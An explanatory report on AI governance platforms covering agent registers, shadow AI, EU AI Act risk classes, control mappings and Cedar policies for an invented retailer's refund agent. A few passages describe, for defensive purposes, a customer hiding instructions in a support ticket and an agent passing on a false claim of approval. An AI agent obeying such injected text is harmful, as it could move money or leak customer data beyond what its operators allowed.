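# AI governance platforms: what they do, how they enforce rules on AI systems, and why standard audits and tests fall short for autonomous agents

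## What an AI governance platform is and what it governs

An AI governance platform is software that an organisation uses to keep a register of its AI systems, work out which laws and principles apply to them, enforce controls on them and collect evidence that the controls work. A control is a measure, such as a cap on refunds or a required approval, that prevents, detects or limits a harm. The register covers both the systems the organisation built and those it bought, including AI features inside ordinary business software. The category is young. The market-research firm IDC compared its vendors in 2023, and IDC's larger rival Gartner published a ranking in June 2026.

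### A compliance officer's day

Suppose a retailer's customer-service department asks a compliance officer to approve an AI agent that will answer support tickets and pay refunds. An AI agent is a system in which a language model decides at run time which actions to take, and in what order, to complete a task. The officer records the agent's purpose, owner, outside suppliers and risk level in a register. *Traccia* (2026), a paper about one AI governance platform, describes compliance officers entering similar information: commercial objectives, relationships with vendors, and a risk profile of low, medium or high.

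*PASTA* (2026), a paper on automated compliance evaluation, reports that practitioners on commercial platforms usually complete a separate structured assessment for each regulation or framework, and that the platform stores the results with the AI system's entry. So the officer next answers one set of questions for the European Union's AI Act and another for the retailer's own policy on customer data, then sends the file to legal and security colleagues for sign-off.

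By noon, a queue has filled with actions that deployed agents took overnight. One agent paid two refunds on the same order. The officer reviews the trace (the recorded sequence of steps) and records an approval or a rejection. The platform in *Traccia* keeps these decisions in a separate database so that the routine deletion of old traces does not remove them. In the afternoon, a scan finds a chatbot that the marketing team never registered. This is an example of shadow AI, the term for AI systems in use that the organisation has not approved or recorded. Then an auditor asks for proof that the refund limit held last quarter, and the officer exports test results, approvals and logs.

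Almost none of this work is engineering. The officer doesn't see the enforcement, which happens somewhere between the agent and the payment system, where software has to refuse any refund above the limit. Products differ most in where they enforce the rules, and the history of the category explains much of the difference.

### Banks, compliance software and model monitoring

The register and the independent review come from banking. *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, the regulator of US national banks), asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, including those under development or recently retired. It also asked for validation by staff who had not built the model and had no stake in the result, and for a review of each model at least once a year. Its guiding principle was "effective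 challenge", meaning criticism from informed, objective people with enough influence to get the model changed. The retailer's officer does much the same work for AI systems in the morning.

The 2011 guidance fits agents less well because it defined a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, such as credit scores, whereas an agent may take actions such as issuing a refund. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A footnote in the full text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, leaves banks to choose controls for these systems under their own risk practices. The regulators also said they plan to ask for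 information on how banks use them.

Governance, risk management and compliance (GRC) software grew up in the 2000s, when companies faced stricter rules on financial reporting after scandals such as Enron's. It is built around periodic assessments and documents, such as forms that a manager signs. In Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), the analyst Lauren Kornutick argues that traditional GRC tools are not equipped for AI risks such as real-time automated decisions, and that organisations must be able to show compliance continuously. She is right about the forms, since one completed each quarter cannot stop an AI system from issuing a refund. But the two kinds of software overlap more than she suggests. Gartner's product directory, *AI Governance Platforms Reviews and Ratings* on Gartner Peer Insights, includes Optro and LogicGate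 Risk Cloud, whose descriptions both call them GRC software. Gartner also expects large enterprises to run an average of ten GRC products by 2028, up from eight in 2025, which gives little reason to think that AI governance platforms are replacing them.

The practice of watching systems after launch comes from machine-learning monitoring, in which data-science teams track deployed models for bias and for drift, the loss of accuracy as live data moves away from the training data. The IDC report *Worldwide Unified AI Governance Platforms 2025–2026 Vendor Assessment* (Schubmehl and Kuppuswamy, 2025) advises buyers to look for a product that covers a system from the start of the project to its retirement, "not just model monitoring or compliance reporting". A monitoring tool can show that a fraud model has become less accurate, but it may not record who approved the model, which law applies to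 it or who is allowed to switch it off.

### Four jobs sold under one name

With this ancestry, it is no surprise that vendors use the same name for quite different products. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), a buyer's guide by the research firm's Dion Hinchcliffe, separates at least four jobs:

- **Running the organisation's AI programme.** The retailer decides who may approve an agent, and on what grounds.
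- **Assuring particular systems.** Someone tests whether the refund agent applies the returns policy correctly.
- **Authorising actions in production.** Software allows or refuses this refund, now.
- **Detecting and responding to attacks.** Software looks for a customer who has hidden instructions to the agent in a support ticket.

Vendors often market a fifth thing alongside these, AI that automates GRC paperwork, which may be useful but does not govern AI at all.

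The jobs overlap, and a product that does one well may barely attempt another. Frontier warns that one product can list every AI system in a company but control only some of them, while another can reliably block a tool call without any link to the business rule behind it. Microsoft's Agent 365 is an example of the first problem. According to Gartner's assessment, reproduced in Quickenden (2026), *Microsoft Leads Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Agent Management*, Agent 365 can discover agents on Amazon's, Google's and Salesforce's platforms and copy them into its register, but it has richer identity, monitoring and policy controls for agents built on Microsoft's own platform or with its developer kit. A buyer who saw only the register might assume that the controls were just as complete.

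### Who sells the platforms

Some companies, such as Credo AI and Holistic AI, specialize in AI governance. Credo AI says it built its platform specifically for this purpose, around a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) that connects a company's AI systems to regulations and known risks. Holistic AI is adding guardian agents, which are AI systems that supervise other AI agents.

GRC vendors, such as Optro (formerly AuditBoard), extend software that auditors and risk managers already use. Cloud providers start from the infrastructure that runs the AI. Microsoft documents settings that restrict which AI models an organisation can use, and InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance From Policy to Runtime Enforcement* describes a Microsoft gateway that sits between agents and their tools. The gateway checks identity, limits request rates and logs requests, without changes to the agent's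 code. Security vendors start from attack detection. Frontier's directory of 46 vendor families and offers includes two of them, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike.

A supplier's origin is a reasonable but only a first guess at which of the four jobs its product does best, and some large business software companies, including IBM and SAP, do not fit neatly into any of these groups. Analysts also disagree about which suppliers belong in the market. IDC placed Microsoft among the leaders in December 2025. Gartner's *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) assessed 13 vendors in June without Microsoft, and in October Gartner ranked Microsoft's Agent 365 in a neighbouring category, "AI agent management platforms", whose definition also includes governance and security controls.

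### Gartner's feature list and market figures

Gartner's definitions matter because vendors advertise by them. IBM's *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026*, for instance, is a sign-up page that offers the June ranking to anyone who fills in a form. In a list last updated in November 2025, Gartner Peer Insights gives eight features that a product must have:

- **Policy enforcement at runtime:** automatic checks on running systems, using access controls and several guardrails (filters or classifiers that check what goes into or comes out of a model).
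- **Audit:** a trail of actions taken in the platform and, where applicable, of activity across the AI life cycle.
- **Interoperability:** connections to other tools, such as those for discovering AI systems or testing their security.
- **Inventory:** a searchable register of AI uses, agents, models and bought services, with owner, purpose, version and status.
- **Workflow and approvals:** routing of new systems through assessment and sign-off.
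- **Data usage mapping:** a record of which data each system uses.
- **Evidence collection:** documents from assessments, tests and repairs.
- **Risk management and regulations:** libraries of risks, laws and standards, including the EU AI Act, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, and ISO 42001, an international standard on AI.

Of these, only the first acts directly on a running system. By June 2026, Gartner was scoring products on 13 capabilities, including dynamic risk scoring and tracking the business value of AI.

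Gartner expects spending on AI governance to reach $492 million in 2026 and pass $1 billion by 2030, or growth of roughly 19% a year. The market is still small, with the 2026 figure less than a tenth of Gartner's own revenue. The same press release also gives $1 billion as the total compliance spending that AI regulation will drive by 2030, and it is hard to see how platforms alone could account for all of that.

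Gartner sells research and advice to both buyers and vendors in this market. Its *2025 Annual Report* says that it helps executives select AI tools and helps technology providers choose product bets, shape their sales strategy and set prices. Gartner maintains that its research is independent, and nothing in the forecast shows otherwise. But because it has vendors as paying customers, it has some interest in the category growing. The release containing the forecast also includes a survey of 360 organisations whose results favour platform users. The figures are best read as an estimate from one well-informed party with an interest in the market.

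### Agents, tool calls and execution paths

Much of the newer demand is for governing agents. Quickenden repeats a Gartner prediction that the average Fortune 500 company could have more than 150,000 agents in use by the end of 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. That is a ten-thousandfold rise in three years, so the prediction deserves even more caution than the spending forecast. Agents are harder to govern for a reason that does not depend on this number.

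An agent works through tool calls, each of which is a request to an outside system, such as a database query, a refund or an email. The execution path is the full sequence of steps an agent takes on one task. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) identifies two features of the path that matter for governance. First, the path isn't fixed in advance, because the language model chooses each step as it goes, and the same agent may take different paths on the same task. Second, the steps interact, because what the agent reads early on becomes part of what it works from later. Kaptein and colleagues have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands.

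The invented retailer's agent handles 5,000 customer service tasks a day with about 10 tool calls each, or 50,000 calls a day, one every 1.7 seconds around the clock. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent reads the ticket, looks up the account, finds the order, checks the returns policy, issues the refund and emails the customer. With the next cracked kettle, it might check the customer's earlier refunds first or ask for a photograph, because it chooses its own steps rather than following a sequence written by a programmer.

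An action matters more than a sentence of text because it can take effect before anyone has a chance to notice a mistake. Once a refund call succeeds, the money has moved, and once an email containing someone else's address is sent, it is already in the wrong inbox. Text can also do harm, as when a wrong answer about the returns policy costs a customer money, but a person usually reads the answer before anything follows from it and may notice the mistake.

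Checking each action separately is also not enough. The agent needs permission to read accounts and permission to send email, and each is harmless on an ordinary ticket. But if it reads one customer's account and then emails the contents to another customer, two permitted steps have caused a data breach. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy make this argument in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a vendor in this field. The paper reports no experiments, but this argument doesn't depend on any, since it follows from what the two steps do together.

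It also determines what the platform has to govern. A list of approved language models would not reveal the breach, because the model might be an approved one. Frontier proposes the "AI-enabled business system" as the unit to govern, which includes the purpose, accountable owner, models, prompts, tools, permissions, suppliers and people affected. The retailer's register entry therefore has to record both which model the agent runs on and that the agent can issue refunds.

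For that agent, the platform's work forms a chain:

1. Register the agent, with its owner, purpose and tools.
2. Work out which laws, standards and company principles apply to it.
3. Turn those rules into checks that software can run.
4. Enforce the checks before release and on tool calls in operation.
5. Send selected actions to a person or another AI for review.
6. Keep records, detect problems and produce evidence for auditors.

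## Registering AI systems and working out which rules apply to them

The chain starts with a register, which can list only the systems that someone has found. The retailer's marketing chatbot, for example, was already running when a scan found it. Organisations look for AI systems in five main ways: asking people, and checking logs, cloud accounts, code and invoices.

### Five ways to find AI systems

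The cheapest method is to ask each department what AI it uses and why. Staff declarations are the only one of the five methods that lets the compliance officer learn a system's purpose directly. They can also uncover tools on personal phones, if people are willing to mention them. They miss AI that staff have forgotten, don't want to admit using or don't recognize as AI, such as a help-desk feature that sorts tickets by urgency.

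Identity and network logs can together reveal a chatbot without relying on anyone to declare it. The company's sign-on service records which outside services staff log in to and which apps they allow to read their mail, while network logs record connections to AI suppliers. These logs miss chatbots used on a phone over the mobile network. They also miss new AI features in approved software, because the traffic goes to the same supplier as before. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) devotes a section to browser and coding-tool extensions that go unnoticed. Log entries show where data went but seldom why it was sent.

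A governance platform can also query cloud providers' management interfaces for lists of the models and agents running in the company's accounts. For agents built there, this automatically supplies technical details such as the model version and permissions. The method covers only the accounts the company knows about, so it misses agents in a separate account that a developer opened with a company card. The lists will probably also include abandoned test agents from the main account.

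Code scans search the company's repositories for AI libraries, model names, access keys and files of model instructions. They can find an agent before it goes live, and they would find the retailer's refund agent. They are of little use for finding bought products or agents that staff assemble in a visual editor without writing code.

Purchasing records cover many of the bought products, and an invoice or card statement usually shows the officer which department to contact. But purchasing records don't show free tools or AI that an existing supplier adds to its product at no extra charge.

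The five lists rarely use the same name for a system. One system may appear as "support bot" in a declaration, as a project number in the cloud and under a supplier's name on an invoice. Someone has to decide which entries refer to the same system, and those decisions affect any estimate of what is missing.

### Estimating what is missing

Suppose the invented retailer's logs turn up 60 AI systems, its staff declare 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The officer now knows of 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 systems. Ecologists who count fish in a lake have a similar problem, and their method, capture-recapture, gives a first answer. The logs found 40 of the 50 declared systems, or 80%. If they also found 80% of all the systems in the company, then 60 is 80% of the total:

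total = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75

On this estimate, five systems are still missing. Allowing for chance, the usual formula gives a range of roughly 70 to 81.

The estimate assumes that the two methods are independent, so that a declared system is no more likely than any other to appear in the logs. In practice it usually is more likely, because staff use approved tools on company laptops and readily declare them, while someone who pastes customer complaints into a chatbot on a personal phone leaves no log and may not declare it. The two methods therefore overlap more than independent methods would, and since the estimate is divided by the overlap, it comes out too low.

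The error can be large. Suppose the retailer has 120 systems, and 45 of them are on personal accounts that no log covers and nobody will declare. Of the other 75, 80% appear in the logs and, independently, two-thirds are declared. The officer again counts 60 systems in the logs, 50 in the declarations and 40 in both, and calculates the same total of 75. The officer can't tell from these numbers whether the company has no hidden systems or 45.

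Other mistakes push the estimate up. Code scans mostly find systems the company built, while invoices mostly find systems it bought, so the two lists overlap very little. If the lists still had 60 and 50 systems but shared only 10, the formula would give 300. Failing to recognise one system under two names also raises the estimate. Missing five of the 40 matches, for example, raises it from 75 to about 86.

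A better check is to pick a department at random and search it thoroughly, using every method and interviewing each employee. If half the systems found there are missing from the register, the officer has good reason to distrust the register for other departments, regardless of the formula's result.

### How common shadow AI is

The best recent measurements come from Netskope, a company that sells network security, and they count people rather than systems. Netskope's *An AI Reality Check* reports that each week 12% of enterprise users bypass approved tools and use personal AI apps instead.

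TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026) reports an earlier Netskope finding that 47% of employees who use generative AI at work do so through personal accounts, based on data from October 2024 to October 2025. The newer, much lower figure is a share of all users in a week, not just those who use generative AI, so it neither contradicts the 47% nor shows a decline.

Both figures come from Netskope's monitoring, so they describe companies that pay for it, and Netskope sells products to companies worried by such figures. The monitoring would probably miss use on personal phones outside the company's network, which would make the true share higher. The figures also provide little information about unregistered agents. An employee who pastes a complaint into a chatbot may leak one customer's data, but an unregistered agent with access to the payment system could keep issuing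 refunds all night.

Netskope says staff do this to get their work done when approved tools arrive too slowly. If that is right, staff will declare more of the tools they use if the retailer promises a quick decision on each one than if it threatens to punish those who admit to using them.

### What a good record contains

Frontier's "AI-enabled business system" covers more than a model, and a record must too. The record for the hypothetical retailer's agent might read as follows.

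| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service, who can switch the agent off |
| Purpose | Answer support tickets and pay refunds under the returns policy; no decisions on credit, hiring or prices |
| Model version | Exact version, supplier and the region where it runs |
| Tools | Account lookup, order search, returns policy, refund, email |
| Data | Names, addresses, order histories, text of tickets |
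| Permissions | Read customer accounts, pay refunds up to the limit, send email from the support address |
| Suppliers | Model supplier, help-desk software company, payment processor |
| People affected | Customers, at about 5,000 tasks a day |
| Risk class | Class, reasons, name of the assessor and date |
| Definition hash | A 64-character fingerprint of the agent's definition |

The purpose field includes what the agent may not do, because under EU law the purpose largely determines the risk class. The exact model version matters even when the purpose stays the same. Frontier points out that swapping models can change quality, cost, the processing region and the company's contractual exposure.

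The platform can use a hash to detect changes to an agent. It first puts everything that defines the agent (its instructions, model version, tool descriptions, permissions and settings) into one file in a fixed order. It then runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing a single word in the file produces a different result. If the platform repeats the calculation each night and compares the result with the register, a tool added on Tuesday will cause a mismatch that night, even if nobody told the officer. The hash doesn't show what changed, so the platform also needs to keep the old file to distinguish a corrected typo from a new power to move money.

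Some changes happen outside the file and leave its hash the same. A supplier may update a model without changing its name, or the payment system may start to accept larger refunds through a tool whose description hasn't changed. Frontier also notes that agents can create subagents. Nobody can register those in advance, but the parent agent's record can state whether the agent may create them and which permissions it may pass on.

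### Risk classes under the EU AI Act

Once the system's purpose is recorded, the officer can work out which rules apply. The EU AI Act places most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. It places lighter duties on the deployer, the company that uses the system. The retailer is both, because it built its agent and uses it.

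The Act sorts systems by risk. It bans some practices outright, such as inferring employees' emotions at work, with narrow exceptions. It allows high-risk systems that meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data, documentation and accuracy. Chatbots and systems that generate content carry transparency duties, which can also apply to a high-risk system. Everything else is minimal risk, which *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes as a residual category where the Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct. In every class, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

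The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe in detail the two routes into the high-risk class. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if a product law listed in Annex I of the Act requires an outside body to assess the product.

The second route covers specific uses that the Act lists in Annex III under eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. An AI system that works in one of these areas is high-risk only if its use is listed. The uses listed under essential services concern public benefits, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, and emergency calls, not a shop's refunds. The retailer's agent is therefore not high-risk, but transparency rules require it to tell customers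 that they are dealing with an AI unless that is already obvious.

A system with a listed use can still be exempt from the high-risk class if the provider shows that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or tidies up work that a person has already finished. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating them using personal data. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database.

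Under the draft, adding a human approver does not by itself lower an agent's risk class. The European Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, and considers the degree of human involvement only as evidence that a system's task is narrow or preparatory. A company also can't avoid the high-risk class by splitting a system up. If several linked agents together serve a high-risk purpose, the Commission would assess them as one system, even if each part alone might be exempt.

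The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts. But they are the best available indication of how regulators will interpret the Act.

### The dates that now apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start dates of the high-risk rules, so the August 2026 date in many older papers and checklists is now wrong.

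| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
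| High-risk products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

The delay does not help the retailer, because its agent already needs its notice. Cobalt, a law firm, stresses that the transparency duties kept their August 2026 date. The Watcher Post's *AI Act, al via le linee guida sulla trasparenza* (2026) describes guidelines that the Commission published in July on when companies must inform users.

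The Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use when the high-risk rules start only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities are an exception and have until August 2030 to bring their systems into line. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", which can include a change of purpose. Companies change an agent's instructions, tools and model far more often than they redesign a medical device, so an agent may not stay exempt for long. The series of hashes in the register would show when it changed.

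A register should record when lawmakers published each rule and when it starts to apply. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) separates the two dates in its test cases for a system that checks agents' actions, so that future rules aren't scored as if they were already enforceable.

### What NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 ask for

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023, describes 72 outcomes under four functions. *Govern* covers policies, roles and accountability, including keeping an inventory of AI systems. *Map* means understanding a system's purpose, setting and possible harms. *Measure* means testing and tracking those risks, and *Manage* means deciding what to do about them, including how to switch off a system that doesn't work as intended. The framework sets no minimum score, so the retailer decides which risks matter most and how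 much of each it will accept.

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. An organisation that follows it must assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people and society. It then chooses controls and writes a "statement of applicability", explaining why it included or left out each of the 38 controls in the standard's annex. After that it has to audit itself, report the results to senior management and correct what went wrong. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against the standard, which they can't do with the NIST framework.

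Both let the retailer set the refund limit. Such documents guide a management system but don't show that a particular product enforces it, as Frontier notes of NIST's framework.

Following ISO/IEC 42001 also doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act. For high-risk systems, only "harmonised standards", which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, create that presumption. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, and the rest are still in development. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because of this delay.

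### A control mapping for the retailer's agent

A control mapping is a table that shows which clauses of laws, standards or principles each control serves. With one, the retailer can build a control once and use it for three sets of rules. A small mapping for the invented agent might look like this.

| Control | EU AI Act | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every chat and email opens with a notice that the customer is dealing with an AI | Article 50(1), informing people | Measure 2.8, examining transparency risks | Annex A.8.2, information for users | Weekly sample of messages from each channel |
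| Software refuses refunds above the limit | None that binds this agent; Article 9 if it were high-risk | Manage 1.3, responding to priority risks | Clause 6.1.3, treating risks | Test refunds above the limit |
| Nightly comparison of the agent's hash with the register | None that binds this agent; Article 11 if it were high-risk | Govern 1.6, keeping an inventory | Annex A.4.2, documenting resources | List of changes and who reviewed them |

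The notice in the first row serves all three, but to different degrees, and a mapping that only ticked three boxes would hide those differences. Article 50 requires the notice. Under Measure 2.8, the organisation examines and documents risks to transparency, so the notice contributes only if someone also checks whether customers see and understand it. Annex A.8.2 calls for broader information for users, and the notice is one part of it.

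The refund limit is probably the most important control on this agent, yet no article of the AI Act requires it. The retailer needs the limit because it could otherwise lose money, and the officer might leave it out of the table if they worked only from the legal clauses.

### Turning a principle into a number

Company principles such as "treat people fairly" need more work than legal clauses before anyone can check them. Someone has to choose what to measure, what threshold to apply and which people to compare.

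Suppose the same invented retailer also uses AI to screen job applications, a high-risk use under Annex III. The system passes 30% of men and 21% of women to interview. The officer divides the lower selection rate by the higher:

21% / 30% = 0.70

US federal guidelines from 1978 introduced the rule of thumb that a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, is evidence of "adverse impact" on the group with the lower rate. The screening system's ratio of 0.70 is below that threshold, so the retailer should investigate. The ratio doesn't prove discrimination, and the AI Act doesn't adopt this threshold.

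A gap of this size could easily arise by chance if the system screened 100 men and 100 women, but almost certainly would not with 1,000 of each. The result also depends on which outcome the officer counts. Rejection rates are 70% for men and 79% for women, a ratio of 0.89, so an officer who applied the four-fifths threshold to rejections would conclude that nothing was wrong. A written metric therefore has to specify which outcome to count, over what period and with how many people, or a team could choose whichever version passes.

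To calculate a ratio by ethnic origin, the retailer would need to know applicants' ethnic origin, which EU data protection law makes difficult. The European Union's 2026 amendments eased this by exceptionally allowing providers and deployers to process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data isn't sufficient. They must delete the data after correcting the bias or when its retention period ends, whichever comes first.

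Accuracy raises similar problems. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points out that only high-risk systems have a direct legal duty to be accurate. The retailer therefore has to choose its own accuracy measure for the refund agent. A high accuracy rate per tool call can still leave many tasks wrong. If 99% of the agent's calls are correct and each task takes 10 calls, only about 90% of tasks come out right (0.99^10), assuming that errors are independent and any one of them spoils the task. At 5,000 tasks a day, nearly 480 would be spoiled.

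### How reliably people and models judge compliance

All of this depends on someone's judgement about what a system is and whether it meets a rule. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) measured how far legal experts agree on compliance. They used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, some written to breach the AI Act. Six people with legal training rated the excerpts from 1 (very unlikely to comply with a given article) to 5 (very likely), and each excerpt received three ratings.

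The experts agreed moderately, scoring 0.651 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Much of the disagreement came from two of them, one consistently strict and the other consistently lenient, and without them the score rises to 0.786. In the worst case, on risk management for a credit-scoring system, the three ratings were 1, 5 and 5. A company that asked only the expert who gave the 1 would have thought its system almost certainly unlawful. On average, the experts disagreed most about the articles on data and accuracy, which is consistent with the difficulty of choosing metrics.

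The same team gave the task to ten language models. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median rating on 113 of the 120 excerpts. OpenAI's smaller o3 mini rated compliance above the experts' median on 54% of excerpts and below it on fewer than 2%. Prompting GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its tendency to overrate compliance but made its ratings worse on every other measure.

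These results are encouraging for a first draft of an assessment, and the models are more than a year old, so current ones may well do better. But a language model wrote the excerpts with instructions on which breach to include, while a real company's documents may leave the breach out. Agreement with the median of three experts also doesn't show that the median is legally right.

Assigning a risk class seems easier for the higher classes than for the lower ones. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tests whether AI systems can sort descriptions into prohibited, high, limited and minimal risk. It attributes stronger results to classes whose limits the Act states explicitly, and weaker ones to classes for which the Act's articles give too little detail. The retailer's agent, like most business software, belongs in the less clearly described classes.

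People can agree much better than the lawyers in AIReg-Bench did. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues gave 150 cases drawn from EU and Austrian rules to two annotators, who agreed on every one. Each case set out a specific action and the evidence for it, and the annotators worked separately without seeing the software's answers. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, also matched them more closely than software that applied fixed rules, which tended to be too cautious. Perfect agreement may partly mean that the cases were easy. Still, deciding whether a particular action may go ahead is probably simpler than deciding whether a twenty-page description shows "appropriate" accuracy, which is a reason for the officer to break vague duties into narrow questions before giving them to a person or a model.

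### Why a completed mapping does not prove compliance

A mapping links a control to a clause but doesn't show whether the control works. If the retailer adds text messaging as a support channel and nobody adds the AI notice to it, the first row of the table will still look complete. But if 400 of the day's 5,000 tasks arrive by text, 400 customers a day won't get the legally required notice. The weekly sample would catch this only if someone had added the new channel to it.

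The mapping also carries over any earlier mistakes. If the officer put the agent in the wrong class, the table will list the wrong rules, and systems that nobody found will be missing from it. The Act's meaning is not settled either, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues make clear that their own software applies the policies an organisation has chosen to encode and doesn't decide whether the organisation is legally compliant.

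### How a new tool can change the risk class

An agent's class can change after the officer has signed it off. Suppose the invented retailer wants to let customers with a broken kettle buy a better one in instalments, and a developer gives the agent a tool that reads a customer's payment history and judges whether to offer credit. Annex III lists evaluating people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the agent is now high-risk. The exemption for low-risk tasks doesn't apply, because the agent is profiling customers. Having an employee approve each offer wouldn't change the class.

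If a bank's separate system makes the credit decision and the agent only passes on the application, the agent might stay outside the class. The European Commission would ask whether the agent's part is separable and whether its output materially influences the decision. It would be much harder to argue that an agent falls outside the class if it summarises the customer's history for the bank than if it only forwards a form.

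The change could easily go unnoticed because the agent keeps the same name, owner and model, and the developer adds the new tool with a few lines of configuration. An annual review might find it eleven months later. The nightly hash comparison would find it the next morning, but only if a change to the tools sends the record back to the officer. A better option is for the retailer to require the officer's review before releasing the new tool.

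The legal position would also change if the retailer had bought the agent. According to the European Commission, a company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendments, the original supplier must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The retailer should check the contract for this exclusion before adding the tool.

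A new use is harder to detect when the agent already has a broad tool. If it can run any query on the customer database, a manager might ask it which customers look safe for credit, and the hash would stay the same because no tool has changed. The register's purpose field rules out credit decisions, but under the draft guidelines, a written exclusion carries little weight if the provider's other materials promote the excluded use. The retailer has to either detect the change by comparing what the agent does with its recorded purpose, or prevent it by replacing the query tool with one that can look up only the orders on the current ticket.

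## Turning written rules into checks that software can run

The control mapping for the invented retailer's agent lists a refund limit, but the table does not enforce it. Someone has to write the limit as policy as code, a written rule expressed so that software can evaluate it and return the same answer each time. Suppose the retailer's manual contains the sentence "Refunds above 200 euros need approval, and customer data must not leave the company." Deciding what that sentence means takes much longer than writing the code for it, which is about twenty lines.

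### Settling the terms, facts and exceptions

The sentence doesn't specify whether the 200-euro limit applies to each payment or to each order. If it applied to each payment, the agent could refund a 350-euro coffee machine in two payments of 175 euros without approval. The compliance officer therefore applies it to the running total of refunds for the order. A total of exactly 200 euros needs no approval because the sentence uses the word "above". The officer decides to refuse refunds in other currencies because this agent serves only customers who pay in euros.

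An approval has to cover a particular order and amount. If the software stored only a yes or no, a manager's approval for 250 euros would also permit 2,500.

Nobody can follow the second half of the sentence literally. The agent's language model runs at an outside supplier, so every ticket leaves the company when the agent reads it. Every email to a customer about their own order also sends customer data outside. The officer allows two exceptions. Suppliers in the register may receive the data their contracts cover, and customers may receive their own data. In practice, the agent may email only the customer on the ticket, and only if it has opened nobody else's account while working on that ticket. This is stricter than the manual, because an agent that opens the wrong account by mistake can no longer reply. But it's much easier to check which accounts the agent opened than whether an email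 contains another customer's data.

The facts for these checks must come from systems the agent can't alter. The payment system supplies earlier refunds, the approval system supplies the approved total, and the help desk supplies the customer's address. If the agent supplied these facts, a customer could falsely claim in a ticket that a manager had approved the refund, and the agent might pass the claim on as fact.

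Finally, the officer has to choose what happens to a large refund that has no approval. It should go to a manager rather than fail. For this reason, the system that Mohsenzadegan and colleagues built can return allow, review or deny. Many policy languages return only allow or deny, so other software has to turn a denial into a request for approval.

### The rule in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In Cedar, the retailer's two rules could look like this:

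```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support-agent",
  action == Action::"pay_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.currency == "EUR" &&
  (context.refund_total_cents <= 20000 ||
   context.refund_total_cents <= context.approved_cents)
};

permit (
  principal == Agent::"support-agent",
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource
)
when {
  context.recipient == context.ticket_customer &&
  [context.ticket_customer].containsAll(context.accounts_read)
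};
```

The principal is whoever requests the action, and the context holds the facts about the request. In the first rule, the refund total is the order's earlier refunds plus the proposed one. The agent may pay if that total is at most 200 euros or at most the sum a manager has approved. The last condition of the second rule means that the agent has opened no account except the one on the ticket.

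Cedar denies any action unless a `permit` rule allows it, so the agent can't delete an account even though neither rule mentions deletion. According to Cedar's documentation, a single matching `forbid` rule overrides any number of `permit` rules.

The choice between the two forms matters when a fact is missing. According to its page on validation, Cedar ignores a policy that produces an error. If the approval system supplies no total for a 250-euro refund, the `permit` above produces an error, Cedar ignores it and the refund fails, as it should. If the officer had instead permitted all refunds and added a `forbid` for large ones without approval, the same missing fact would disable the `forbid`, and the agent would pay the refund. Cedar can catch errors such as misspelt names in advance by checking policies against a schema, which lists the facts that each request contains.

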